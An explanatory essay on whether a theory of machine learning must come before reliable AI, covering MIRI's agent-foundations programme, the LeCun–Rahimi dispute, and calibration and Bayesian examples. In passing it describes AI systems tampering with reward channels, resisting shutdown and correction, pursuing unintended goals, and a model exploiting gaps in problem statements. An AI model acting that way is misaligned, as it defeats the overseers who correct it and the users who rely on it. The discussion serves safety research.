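# Whether theoretical foundations must come before progress on machine learning reliability

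## What the dispute is about

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program's behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers to data instead of from hand-written rules. No one can fully explain why the methods work as well as they do, and researchers disagree about whether such an explanation is needed before the resulting systems can become reliable. In 2017 Nate Soares debated this publicly with Daniel Dewey. Soares then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, and Dewey led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder. Soares cited "the usefulness of Bayesian justifications in modern ML" as an example of what he meant by foundational understanding, and he wondered whether he and Dewey had miscommunicated or really disagreed about how useful such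 justifications are.

Either could be true, because "reliable" and "theory" each cover several things that are easy to run together.

### What reliability includes

Reliability is the degree to which a system does what its makers and users intend across the conditions it will meet, including rare and unfamiliar ones. Engineers who certify physical machines define it more precisely, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies their approach to AI. Under this approach, a claim of reliability has to state what counts as a failure, which operating conditions and period the claim covers, and what evidence supports it. The evidence no longer applies once someone changes the model, the prompt or the tools around the model.

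A benchmark score does not establish that a system is reliable. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the usual score is accuracy, the share of tasks a system gets right. Suppose one agent (a model that acts through software tools) always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has a 50% chance of success on every task. Both have an accuracy of 50%. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but can't predict when the second will succeed because its chance of success is the same on every task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by running each task several times, taking the share *p* of successful runs, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.

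Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model answers ten questions with 80% confidence in each answer. If eight answers are right, its confidence matches its accuracy, and if only five are, it was overconfident by 30 percentage points. Ten answers are too few to show much, because a perfectly calibrated model would get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, and five or fewer about 3% of the time. With more data, researchers group the answers into bands by stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

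Good calibration does not require much knowledge, since anyone who gives 50% to heads on every toss of a fair coin is well calibrated. More knowledge does not guarantee it either. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 language models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and found an average confidence of 88% against 79% correct. That gap looks tolerable, but the results varied with difficulty. The models were underconfident on easy material and overconfident when guessing a person's age at death to within a year, where their confidence averaged 34% and they were right less than 10% of the time.

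In a more recent and starker case, described in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, with a probability for each. The average probability for the 87 problems that passed an audit was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine. Solving nine open problems is remarkable, but the forecast was very poor, and answering 50% every time would have been more accurate. The ratings still helped predict which problems the model would solve, since it solved four of the 17 it rated at 75% or more and five of the other 70.

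Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million test miles without incident. That record supports a low failure rate only while road conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. More than one solution can also fit the same training data. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that two neural networks (the layers of adjustable numbers behind most current AI) can do equally well on the training set but compute their answers in different ways, and so give different answers on new inputs. In one well-known experiment from the early 2020s, an agent seemed to have learned to fetch a coin at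 the right-hand end of a video-game level, but it had learned to go right and ran past the coin when the researchers moved it.

The severity of rare failures also matters. An agent that behaves safely 99 times in a hundred and does something catastrophic on the hundredth has an excellent average, which is why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and report it separately. Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure, and failures occur independently at a constant rate, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that through flight testing alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic error, or some 340,000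 years for a single aircraft.

Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated and still pursue goals that conflict with its user's. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The designers may write down a goal that differs from the one they meant, or they may write down the right goal but the system may learn a different one in training.

### Bayes' rule

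The theory Soares had in mind is a rule for changing one's mind. Bayesian inference starts from a set of hypotheses, each with a prior, its probability before the data come in. One multiplies each prior by how well the hypothesis predicted the data, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled numbers are the posteriors. In symbols, for hypothesis *H* and data *D*:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_i P(D \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}$$

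An engineer receives a crate of sensors, and the first one fails its bench test. Four crates in five are good. One sensor in ten fails the test in a good crate, and half fail in a bad one. She never considers that the test bench might be broken and fail every sensor, which amounts to giving that hypothesis a prior of zero.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of a failed test | Prior × chance | Posterior |
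|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good crate | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Bad crate | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Broken bench | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.18, and dividing each by 0.18 gives the posteriors. One failure has raised the probability of a bad crate from 20% to 56%. If twenty sensors fail in a row, the engineer ends up almost certain that the crate is bad, even though a bad crate would produce such a run about once in a million times and a broken bench would produce it every time. This happens because she gave the broken bench a prior probability of zero, and zero times anything is zero. If she had given it a prior of one in a thousand, she would have ended up more than 99.9% sure that the bench was broken.

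Her arithmetic was faultless, but her prior was wrong, and the updating rule doesn't specify where priors come from. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, subjective Bayesians accept any prior whose probabilities are consistent with each other, while objective Bayesians also want belief spread evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some. Posteriors are calibrated when the prior and the predictions match the world, but if the prior gave the truth zero probability, no amount of correct updating can fix it. In a 2015 essay for MIRI, Soares writes that probability theory lets a designer check for such zeros, which mark what the system cannot learn. Whether Bayesian methods have made neural networks more reliable in practice is a separate question from whether the rule is right.

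### What counts as a theory

A theoretical foundation is a general, usually mathematical account from which one can derive how a system should or will behave. Deriving how a system should behave is a different task from deriving how it will behave, and researchers have used the word "theory" for three quite different projects.

An account of ideal reasoning, of which Bayes' rule is the best-known part, describes how a system should weigh evidence and make choices. MIRI's programme of highly reliable agent design sought a complete and principled account of reasoning and decision. Soares observes in the MIRI essay that probability theory is useful because it helps people work out where an algorithm that handles uncertainty will succeed and how it could fail. Nobody sets out to build a perfect Bayesian reasoner, and MIRI never planned to run its ideal either. The weak point is the step from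 the ideal to a real system. A trained network may approximate the ideal well, badly, or in no usable sense, and researchers cannot tell which by studying the ideal alone.

A guarantee is a proved statement that a system has some property whenever listed assumptions hold. The scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Because a proof can cover every case, this kind of theory is the best suited to worst-case behaviour, but a guarantee is only as reliable as its assumptions. Khaitan and colleagues encountered this problem on a small scale. Two of ChatGPT's answers were correct, machine-checked solutions to the problems as the list stated them, but each statement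 lacked a condition that the original problem needed. The answers exploited the gap, so the researchers did not count them.

A predictive science of training is closer to physics. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose the name "learning mechanics" for a mathematical, experimentally tested theory of how neural networks train. They put accurate predictions of the average case ahead of rigorous bounds on the worst case, and they mostly want to describe aggregate quantities, much as a physicist describes the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. A mature learning mechanics might predict a model's error rate before training and still not show whether the model would behave very badly in a particular case. Simon and colleagues concede that theory currently plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning, the training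 of many-layered networks.

### How strong the claim is

A precondition claim is a claim that engineers cannot reach some reliability goal, or cannot reach it safely, until a given theory exists. People make four versions of this claim, which differ in strength, and evidence that refutes one version may not weaken another.

The strictest version of the claim is that theory is necessary. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call provable safety "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches people across most kinds of task. If a guarantee means a proof, this is close to true by definition, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves distinguish a world that turns out safe from one in which people have extremely high confidence that it is. Their prediction that malicious AGIs will very likely find and exploit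 the holes in anything unproved has more content, and could be wrong. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say that a deep scientific understanding of how data shapes a model's internal structure, and how that structure affects behaviour on new inputs, is "necessary" for AI alignment, the problem of getting a system to try to do what people want. A single powerful system that stayed aligned without such understanding would refute them, though it might be hard to know that a system had stayed aligned.

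A narrower version of the claim holds that theory must come first only where nobody could repair a failure afterwards. In the MIRI essay, Soares grants that trial and error has produced many useful applications, but he writes that "trial and error alone won't cut it" for designing an agent far more intelligent than people. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise place the burden of demonstrating safety guarantees on developers above some threshold of risk or capability. Even a strong record of chatbots improving with each release is weak evidence against this version, because people were still around to fix each of those failures.

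Soares also argues in the same MIRI essay that before researchers have a formal understanding of a problem, "we may not be able to tell when we're making progress". This could be true even where every failure does little harm, if a team kept fixing the faults it could see without knowing whether the others were increasing. A test that reliably predicted behaviour in real use, with no theory behind it, would be evidence against this claim.

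The mildest version is that theory helps. Soares allows that neural network researchers could probably have got quite far without a formal grasp of probability, but he expects they would have had a harder time designing highly reliable algorithms. Simon and colleagues hope theory will reduce trial and error in choosing training settings and eventually give safety work firmer foundations. The dispute over this version is mostly about how much theory helps compared with spending the same years on building and testing. The MIRI essay alone contains three of the four versions, which may be one reason its defenders and critics can end up arguing about different claims.

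People have taken four positions on these questions. Soares and his colleagues at MIRI wanted the basic theory of reasoning and decision worked out before anyone builds a system too powerful to correct. Dewey doubted that such a theory would apply to the systems people were likely to build. He put more hope in training systems to reason in ways that people approve of, and in using early failures to find what was missing. Simon and colleagues expect a science of training to develop alongside practice, drawing on its experiments and gradually supplying the missing theory. Dalrymple and colleagues, like Tegmark and Omohundro, think a sufficiently dangerous system should come with a proof of safety that outsiders can check.

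## The case for understanding first

Soares wrote *MIRI's Approach* for a fundraising drive in 2015, when MIRI's research team had three members. He had to explain to donors why those three should work on mathematics that no AI system would run.

### Why testing is not enough

Soares calls extensive testing "essential, but not sufficient" for a machine smarter than its designers. He illustrates this with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the best of many candidate designs and varies them. Human engineers build oscillators with capacitors, but one of the resulting designs did not use them. Instead, the tracks on its circuit board acted as a radio aerial, and the circuit amplified an oscillating signal from a nearby computer.

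The circuit did what the researchers wanted on the bench, but it would have failed in a room without a computer. Soares adds that tests on a simulated board would not have revealed the danger, because a simulation includes only the features its makers think are relevant, and they would have left out radio reception. He concludes that designers also need to understand how a search works and why they should expect it to produce only satisfactory solutions.

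The example shows that testing has a gap more clearly than it shows how to fill it. Physicists had understood aerials for about a century, so Bird and Layzell had a theory of radio available but no reason to think of it. They might have learned from a general theory of search to expect surprises, but not this particular one. They could have ruled it out by allowing only parts whose behaviour they understood, or caught it by moving the circuit to another room.

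People may be unable to correct a sufficiently powerful AI system after it fails. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain why in MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Engineers correct a present-day system by shutting it down and editing its code. A system smarter than people could acquire new hardware, rewrite its own software or create other agents to act for it. It would also have a motive to do so, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference. If this is right, the first serious failure could be impossible to repair. If it is wrong, the evolved radio is weaker support for understanding first, because two researchers found and understood that fault without much trouble.

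### The Jupiter-sized computer

MIRI could not test a machine that did not exist, so Soares needed another way to find problems worth working on. He asked which problems would remain if the challenge were far simpler, in particular if programmers had a computer the size of Jupiter.

Some hard problems disappear. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. With enough computing power, a programmer could treat every computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discard the programs that conflict with what the box has done so far, and choose the plan that the surviving programs predict will score best. Shorter programs get more weight. In simplified form, the machine picks the plan *π* that maximises

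$$\sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}\,S(p,\pi)$$

where the sum runs over the surviving programs, ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits, and *S*(*p*, *π*) is the score that *p* predicts for the plan. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. This is Bayesian inference with a prior that favours simplicity, plus a rule for acting, and it is close to AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. Nobody could run it on real hardware, but it does define what solving the problem would mean.

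The box has to be indestructible because the formula depends only on the score. If the machine could open the box, the highest-scoring plan would probably be to rewire it to show the maximum score forever.

The goal could instead be to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. No box gives out a score for diamond, so the machine has to count the diamond in its own predictions. But its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that fit the observations, and they may not contain anything labelled "carbon atom". Even a model with labelled atoms causes trouble once the machine learns more physics and replaces the atoms with protons, neutrons and electrons, because the goal still refers to atoms. A programmer could have a person press a reward button on seeing diamond, but then the machine would be pursuing button presses. Soares concluded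 that nobody could write the diamond program even for the Jupiter-sized computer, and that AI researchers therefore lacked concepts as well as computing power.

Soares uses chess as a precedent. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and chess moves do not. He was right that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had a person hidden inside, but his general argument was wrong. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a program could play perfect chess by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. The full tree of moves is far too large to compute, and nearly half a century passed before Deep Blue beat the world champion with a search that relied on approximations. Soares argues that someone with only Poe's knowledge could not have written Deep Blue, because they would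 not have known what it was supposed to approximate.

He sees probability theory, another ideal that nobody implements in practice, the same way. For centuries, people who tried to reason exactly about chance arrived at paradoxes, until Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave the subject firm foundations. Soares and Fallenstein add that a theory makes delegation safer. Someone who understands ideal Bayesian inference can ask a capable machine for better and better approximations to it. Without the theory, they could only ask for good ways to revise their confidence, and would not know exactly what they were asking for.

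This is why Soares says that without a formal account "we can't be quite sure what the problem is", let alone whether a solution is near. One example in the agenda is Hutter and Shane Legg's definition of intelligence as, roughly, the ability to earn reward across a wide range of environments. Because the definition was mathematical, Soares and Fallenstein could see that the top scorers would probably be agents that seize control of the channel that delivers the reward. Formal work can therefore expose a badly posed problem, but here it did not supply the right one, which the agenda lists as still to be found.

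Chess is a favorable example, however, because its rules define winning, so perfect play had a definition long before Shannon. In the essay's comments, one reader doubted that unlimited computing power makes a problem simpler. Soares answered that a programmer can always leave spare power unused. Another reader replied that the assumption could still draw attention to the wrong questions, because a machine with limited resources has no single true model of the world, only several rough ones that it switches between. Such a machine would never have to deal with atoms vanishing from the true model. It would still need to keep its concept of diamond attached to the right things as its models changed, but the reader thought experimental machine learning was the best way to solve that.

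In the same exchange, Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how their AI built its picture of the world. He strongly expected a step-by-step explanation rather than "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". So far, the people who build the most capable systems are much closer to giving the second answer. His expectation looks wrong as a forecast of how capable AI would arrive, but he cared about a different question, which was whether anyone should trust a system its makers can't explain.

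### What the research covered

The 2014 agenda divided highly reliable agent design into four main topics. One of these, realistic world models, covered the diamond problem and a flaw in AIXI. AIXI stands outside the world it models and exchanges signals with it, whereas a real machine is part of the world it has to model.

The work on decision theory concerned what "the best action" means for a program whose code already determines what it will do. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. But if the other player is an exact copy, both will make the same choice, so each gets 3 or each gets 1. Standard causal reasoning still recommends defecting because it treats the copy's choice as fixed. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory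 that handles this case and harder ones, such as a copy in a different programming language or one that behaves identically only 98% of the time.

Logical uncertainty is doubt about the consequences of what one already knows. For example, a person can have the complete plans for an elaborate machine that drops a ball from one of two chutes and still not know which chute it will use, because working it out takes too long. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, since it assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of its hypotheses.

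Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself. A system that designs its own successor cannot check everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor for general reasons, and an obvious one is that both use the same sound rules of proof. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the consistency of a successor that uses the same rules.

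Solving all four would not have been enough for safety. The agenda separately covers two further problems, making an agent accept correction and giving it the right goals.

None of this obviously applies to neural networks, but in 2017 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, tried to explain the connection. She distinguished top-level reasoning, which a system's designers understand as an algorithm, from subsystem reasoning, which the top level produces and the designers do not understand in that way. In DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, the search through possible moves, a relative of Shannon's tree, and the procedure that trained the networks were both top-level reasoning. Whatever the networks did to judge a position was subsystem reasoning.

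As Taylor reconstructed MIRI's worry, the first AI systems able to change the world decisively will be good at planning towards outcomes. On the usual path of development, this planning will arise in a subsystem and probably serve a goal that nobody chose, which would be catastrophic in a powerful enough system. MIRI hoped to find the core of good planning through theory, so that designers could build it in at the top level. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had prompted the analysis, was most sceptical of the first premise. He thought the first decisive systems might plan well only in limited domains, as AlphaGo did. Taylor pointed out that search algorithms like AlphaGo's already handle part of logical uncertainty without a full theory of it, and that designers might continue to rely on such working knowledge.

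Soares wrote in his reply to Taylor that he would be less worried if he thought people had to understand good reasoning before they could build a highly capable system. He was afraid that they would build one without that understanding, so the arrival of capable models with no theory behind them does not refute him.

### Four arguments for the same work

People defended this research for different reasons, and what the research must achieve varies greatly with the reason. Rice and Manheim (2022) sorted the reasons into four cases in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*.

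| Case | What its defenders claim | What the research must deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | The work gives some help with safety | Useful results of any kind |
| Deconfusion | Nobody can align advanced AI while so confused about what agents and reasoning are | Clearer concepts |
| Precise specification | Designers need a theory from which they can build a safe system from the ground up | A precise theory that covers at least one advanced system |
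| Prediction | Researchers need a theory that predicts roughly what any agent will do | A precise theory that covers every system |

Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it still holds after people have built two or more levels of abstraction on top of it, as they have with theories in physics. An imprecise theory supports at most one level and, like an analogy, helps only locally. Precise specification needs a theory that lets people understand and predict how at least one AI system will act, while prediction needs a theory that does this for every AI system, including neural networks whose inner workings nobody can read.

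MIRI researchers mostly argued for deconfusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, compared aligning AI without such understanding to building a Moon rocket without calculus. Abram Demski, also at MIRI, wrote that he did not think there was "a true rationality out there in the world", but that safety work seemed fairly hopeless while people were still so confused. He also expected that designers would one day be able to build agents from the ground up. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who made the prediction case, although John Wentworth, a safety researcher elsewhere, did.

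Critics mostly objected to the versions of the argument that call for precise theories. Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, expected MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise to build on, and Dewey doubted that they would apply to practical systems. Neither objection fully applies to someone who only wants clearer concepts, but Shah also argued that imprecise ideas will not survive all the steps between a concept and a working machine. Richard Ngo, another researcher in the field, made the simpler objection that experiments on machine learning systems also clear up confusions, and that cognitive psychology might too. Ngo's objection seems hard to answer, because the less precise the understanding that safety requires, the weaker the reason to look for it in mathematics about ideal agents.

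### From useful to required

Even if Soares is right that solutions in principle will prove as widely useful as probability theory, it does not follow that the theory has to come first. Statistics is useful to any hospital, but people ran hospitals for centuries without it. A theory developed later can also explain and help repair existing systems.

Soares and Fallenstein grant that "in many cases, application has preceded theory", but argue that where mistakes can kill people, it is crucial that "certain theoretical insights come first". When the stakes are that high, designers do need very good grounds for confidence before they switch a system on. It does not follow that theory can provide those grounds, or that nothing else could.

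The agenda is weakest on whether the theory would apply to the system people build. Soares and Fallenstein divide formal understanding into an exact account of the problem and an account of why a particular practical system should be expected to solve it. They concede that the second account has to wait until such systems exist. So even on their plan, theory comes first for only part of the work, and engineers who already have a trained network would need the part that comes later.

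Soares also argues from history that people have a reasonably good record of laying theoretical foundations decades in advance. His examples are Alan Turing and Alonzo Church on computation, Kolmogorov on probability and Shannon on chess. He cites only successes, so his examples cannot show how often such attempts fail.

One could also conclude from high stakes and a missing theory that nobody should build the system. Soares did not draw that conclusion in 2015, but he has since.

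### What MIRI concluded

In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a new, largely unpublished programme that sought foundations for AI without gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He could not say whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive.

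That verdict was about the 2017 programme, not the 2014 agenda. MIRI went on supporting the older line of research on a smaller scale. Its public work in 2020 included infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoning when the truth may not be among one's hypotheses, the problem faced by the engineer with the broken test bench. But MIRI (2024) judged that the whole field, "including at MIRI", had made little progress compared with what was needed.

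The 2014 agenda favoured research that would help people align AI systems rather than build powerful ones, but Soares later came to think the two were hard to separate. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he argued that anyone who works out how a messy system functions will also see how to make it more capable, probably before they see how to direct it, so alignment will "always be in catch-up mode". On this view, a successful theory of AI could itself be dangerous.

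He also argued that a good theory may fail the first time it really matters. Newtonian mechanics passed a great many tests, but engineers who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would get the wrong answer. Their only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as the one in Mercury's orbit. Similarly, a theory of artificial minds could fit every laboratory result and still break down when a system first has a real opportunity to overpower its makers.

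In the 2015 essay, understanding was supposed to supply the confidence that tests could not. Soares's view in 2023 is in some tension with this, because he thought that the understanding would need testing too and that the decisive test might allow only one attempt. He advised people to "stop entirely" and look for another route to a good future. His fallback was to make AI a science again, but only if people could prevent that science from causing a catastrophe first.

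MIRI as an institution made the same change in its 2024 strategy update, which put policy and public communication ahead of research. It aimed for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity's understanding "has drastically changed". MIRI had lost hope in technical solutions but had become somewhat more hopeful about governments, because the public and policymakers had taken warnings about AI more seriously than it expected. Soares and Yudkowsky went further and thought people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment at all. Their colleague Lisa Thiergart dissented in a note to the update. She thought research was what MIRI did best in the longer run, and wanted more of it to be empirical.

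Yudkowsky and Soares still call for understanding in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title's prediction applies only if AI is built with methods like today's and, as MIRI (2025) quotes it, with "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". In the book's online supplement, under *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they grant that engineering usually matures through trial and error. Early submarines flooded, crashed and exploded, and their builders learned from it. They do not think alignment can mature this way. MIRI now funds only a small amount of technical alignment research, and its recent work is mostly governance memos and public communication.

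So MIRI no longer expects the theory to arrive in time, but it still holds that the theory is necessary. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) expressed pessimism about solving alignment "in time", and the halt MIRI wants would last until someone finds a realistic path. MIRI's lack of success is evidence that the theory is hard to find, and it counts against Soares's confidence that researchers can lay such foundations decades ahead. This evidence is limited, since one commenter on the 2024 update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original line of attack. It is much weaker evidence that the theory is unnecessary.

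Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also defend the claim, but they want a theory of trained networks, which were not among MIRI's four topics. They compare AI with earlier powerful and dangerous technologies, and argue that people should not expect a shallow, empirical understanding of how AI systems develop to be enough for safety.

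## The case for building first

Most working methods in machine learning came from people who tried things and kept what worked. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, called this alchemy in an award speech at NIPS, the field's main conference. Yann LeCun replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. LeCun directed AI research at Facebook and had developed convolutional networks, the image-reading neural networks that banks used in the 1990s to process cheques. He called the charge insulting and wrong.

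### Why theory tends to come later

LeCun argued that engineers have almost always built an artefact before anyone had the theory to explain it, with examples including the telescope, the steam engine and the computer. His explanation was that theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena, and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He still called understanding "a good thing", had organised many workshops for mathematicians and deep learning researchers, and told Rahimi to work on the missing theory instead of complaining about it.

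If LeCun is right, people who demand theory first are asking for work that few theorists will do until there is a system to study. MIRI's researchers are a partial exception, because they theorized about machines that nobody had built. But they started by assuming a computer the size of Jupiter, which is the sort of simplification LeCun would expect.

LeCun compared researchers who stick to provable methods to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light, knowing that the keys are somewhere else. A post on a theoretical computer science blog, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, grants that this is a poor way to find keys, but argues that someone who wants to understand the terrain can sensibly start where the light is good and work outwards. That is a fair defence of studying simple models, though it doesn't show that this work will produce the answers people need in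 time.

Rahimi softened his position within hours. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), he explained that the rigour he wanted was "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun liked simple theorems too, but he suspected that there might be none specific to neural networks, just as there is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under each other's gravity. Engineers still have a theory of that motion in Newton's laws, which they use to compute the paths step by step and steer spacecraft. A theory of neural networks could likewise lack simple theorems and still be good enough to rely on.

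### Whether the demand for proof held neural networks back

LeCun also wrote that attitudes like Rahimi's had led the field to abandon neural networks "for over 10 years" even though they worked.

Training a model means searching for the settings that minimise its loss, a number that measures its errors on the training data. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a search that keeps going downhill reaches the lowest point. A neural network's loss has many hills and valleys, and no theorem guaranteed that training would find a good solution. The support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes of data by the widest margin it can, had a convex loss and a theory that bounded its errors on new data. LeCun claims that researchers preferred SVMs and similar methods because they could prove things about them.

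In *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?* (2007), LeCun diagnosed the NIPS community with "acute convexivitis" and called theoretical guarantees overrated, though he also urged his audience to look for them aggressively. Neural networks had gone out of fashion. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt recall that the NIPS organisers had noticed that submissions for 2000 were less likely to be accepted if they had "neural networks" in the title, and more likely if they were on SVMs or Bayesian networks.

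Whether the networks worked better depends on the test. The first two rows below give error rates that Simard and colleagues collected, and the last two come from LeCun's 2007 talk.

| Test | Best SVM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, networks of the 1990s | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Handwritten digits, network of 2003 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Objects on a plain background | 11.6% | 5.8% |
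| Objects shifted about on a cluttered background | 43.3% | 7.8% |

On the digits, a standard test at the time, the SVM matched the older networks or did slightly better. (The test had 10,000 images, so 0.1% is ten images.) Simard and colleagues' network beat the SVM when they added training digits warped to imitate an unsteady hand. When they only shifted, rotated and skewed the digits, the network tied with the SVM at 0.6% error. LeCun's results favor the network by much more, on a harder test with 291,600 training images, nearly five times as many as the digit test had. Even there, the lowest error, 5.9%, came from replacing the network's last layer with an SVM, which was trained on the features the network had learned.

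This pattern fits the explanation in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, a 2012 online course by Geoffrey Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues. Hinton had no reason to play down any prejudice against neural networks, since LeCun had worked under him in the 1980s and the two later campaigned together to revive them. The course lists "fancier theory" as only one of several attractions of SVMs, which also needed less expertise and gave repeatable results. It attributes the failure of neural networks in the 1990s to computers that were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small, and networks that were too small and started from badly chosen settings. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) also attributes the failure to hardware, and *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) estimates that computers with graphics chips were by then a million times as powerful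 as an early-1990s desktop.

Hinton's lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, describes a 1995 bet between two researchers at Bell Labs. Larry Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why big neural networks worked well on large datasets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of SVMs, bet that they wouldn't, and also that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. No such theory had appeared by 2000, but people were still using the networks in 2005.

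LeCun's own account also includes reasons other than theory for the neglect of neural networks. In an interview with Tom Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the field's history, he repeats that people dropped them because the theory was unsatisfactory. But he says he stopped working on them himself from about 1996 to 2001 because his employer, AT&T, had split up, which cut his group off from the cheque-reading business and left his patents with a company that didn't know what they were. He also recalls that NIPS refused to host a deep learning workshop in 2007, and that a computer vision conference turned down a paper with leading results a few years later. As he tells it, those reviewers had barely heard of convolutional networks, didn't believe the results, and wondered why anyone would learn features that people could design by hand, but they didn't ask for a proof.

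Ten years is about right for research, but industry kept using neural networks to detect credit card fraud. Hinton dates the loss of interest to the late 1990s, and *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the turn to AlexNet's breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. The taste for provable methods probably prolonged the neglect, especially after about 2005, when results like LeCun's were available. But it is unlikely to be the main cause, because even with more open-minded reviewers, researchers in 1998 would still have had small datasets and slow computers. A benchmark result eventually changed opinion. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher who took part in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), remembers "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and thinks the field might have held out much longer without a striking result on a test that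 everyone understood.

Even if LeCun were entirely right about this history, the history would show only that researchers should not use provability to decide which methods to explore. Soares was worried about which systems people should switch on, and a field can be strict about that while exploring methods freely. LeCun's evidence is also about accuracy, which is not enough for the systems Rahimi had in mind, those that govern healthcare. Dotan and Milli (2019) point out in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that deep learning typically looks better when researchers compare methods on accuracy than on robustness or interpretability.

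### Dewey's doubts about MIRI's theory

Dewey took MIRI's worry more seriously than LeCun took Rahimi's. In 2017 he assessed research on highly reliable agent design for Open Philanthropy, which had to decide how much of it to fund. He and his colleagues spent over 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for the research, and he ended up with a simple version of MIRI's argument. In this version, designers who lack a satisfying account of how a system should reason and decide will make many mistakes. Even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic, and people may be unable to intervene afterwards. The main reason to understand such a system before building it is therefore to guard against problems that nobody has thought of.

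Dewey agreed that people would eventually lose the ability to intervene in some systems, that some mistakes would be catastrophic, and that everyone should be very worried if they had no description of an advanced system that gave them confidence in it. But he doubted that MIRI's research would produce that description.

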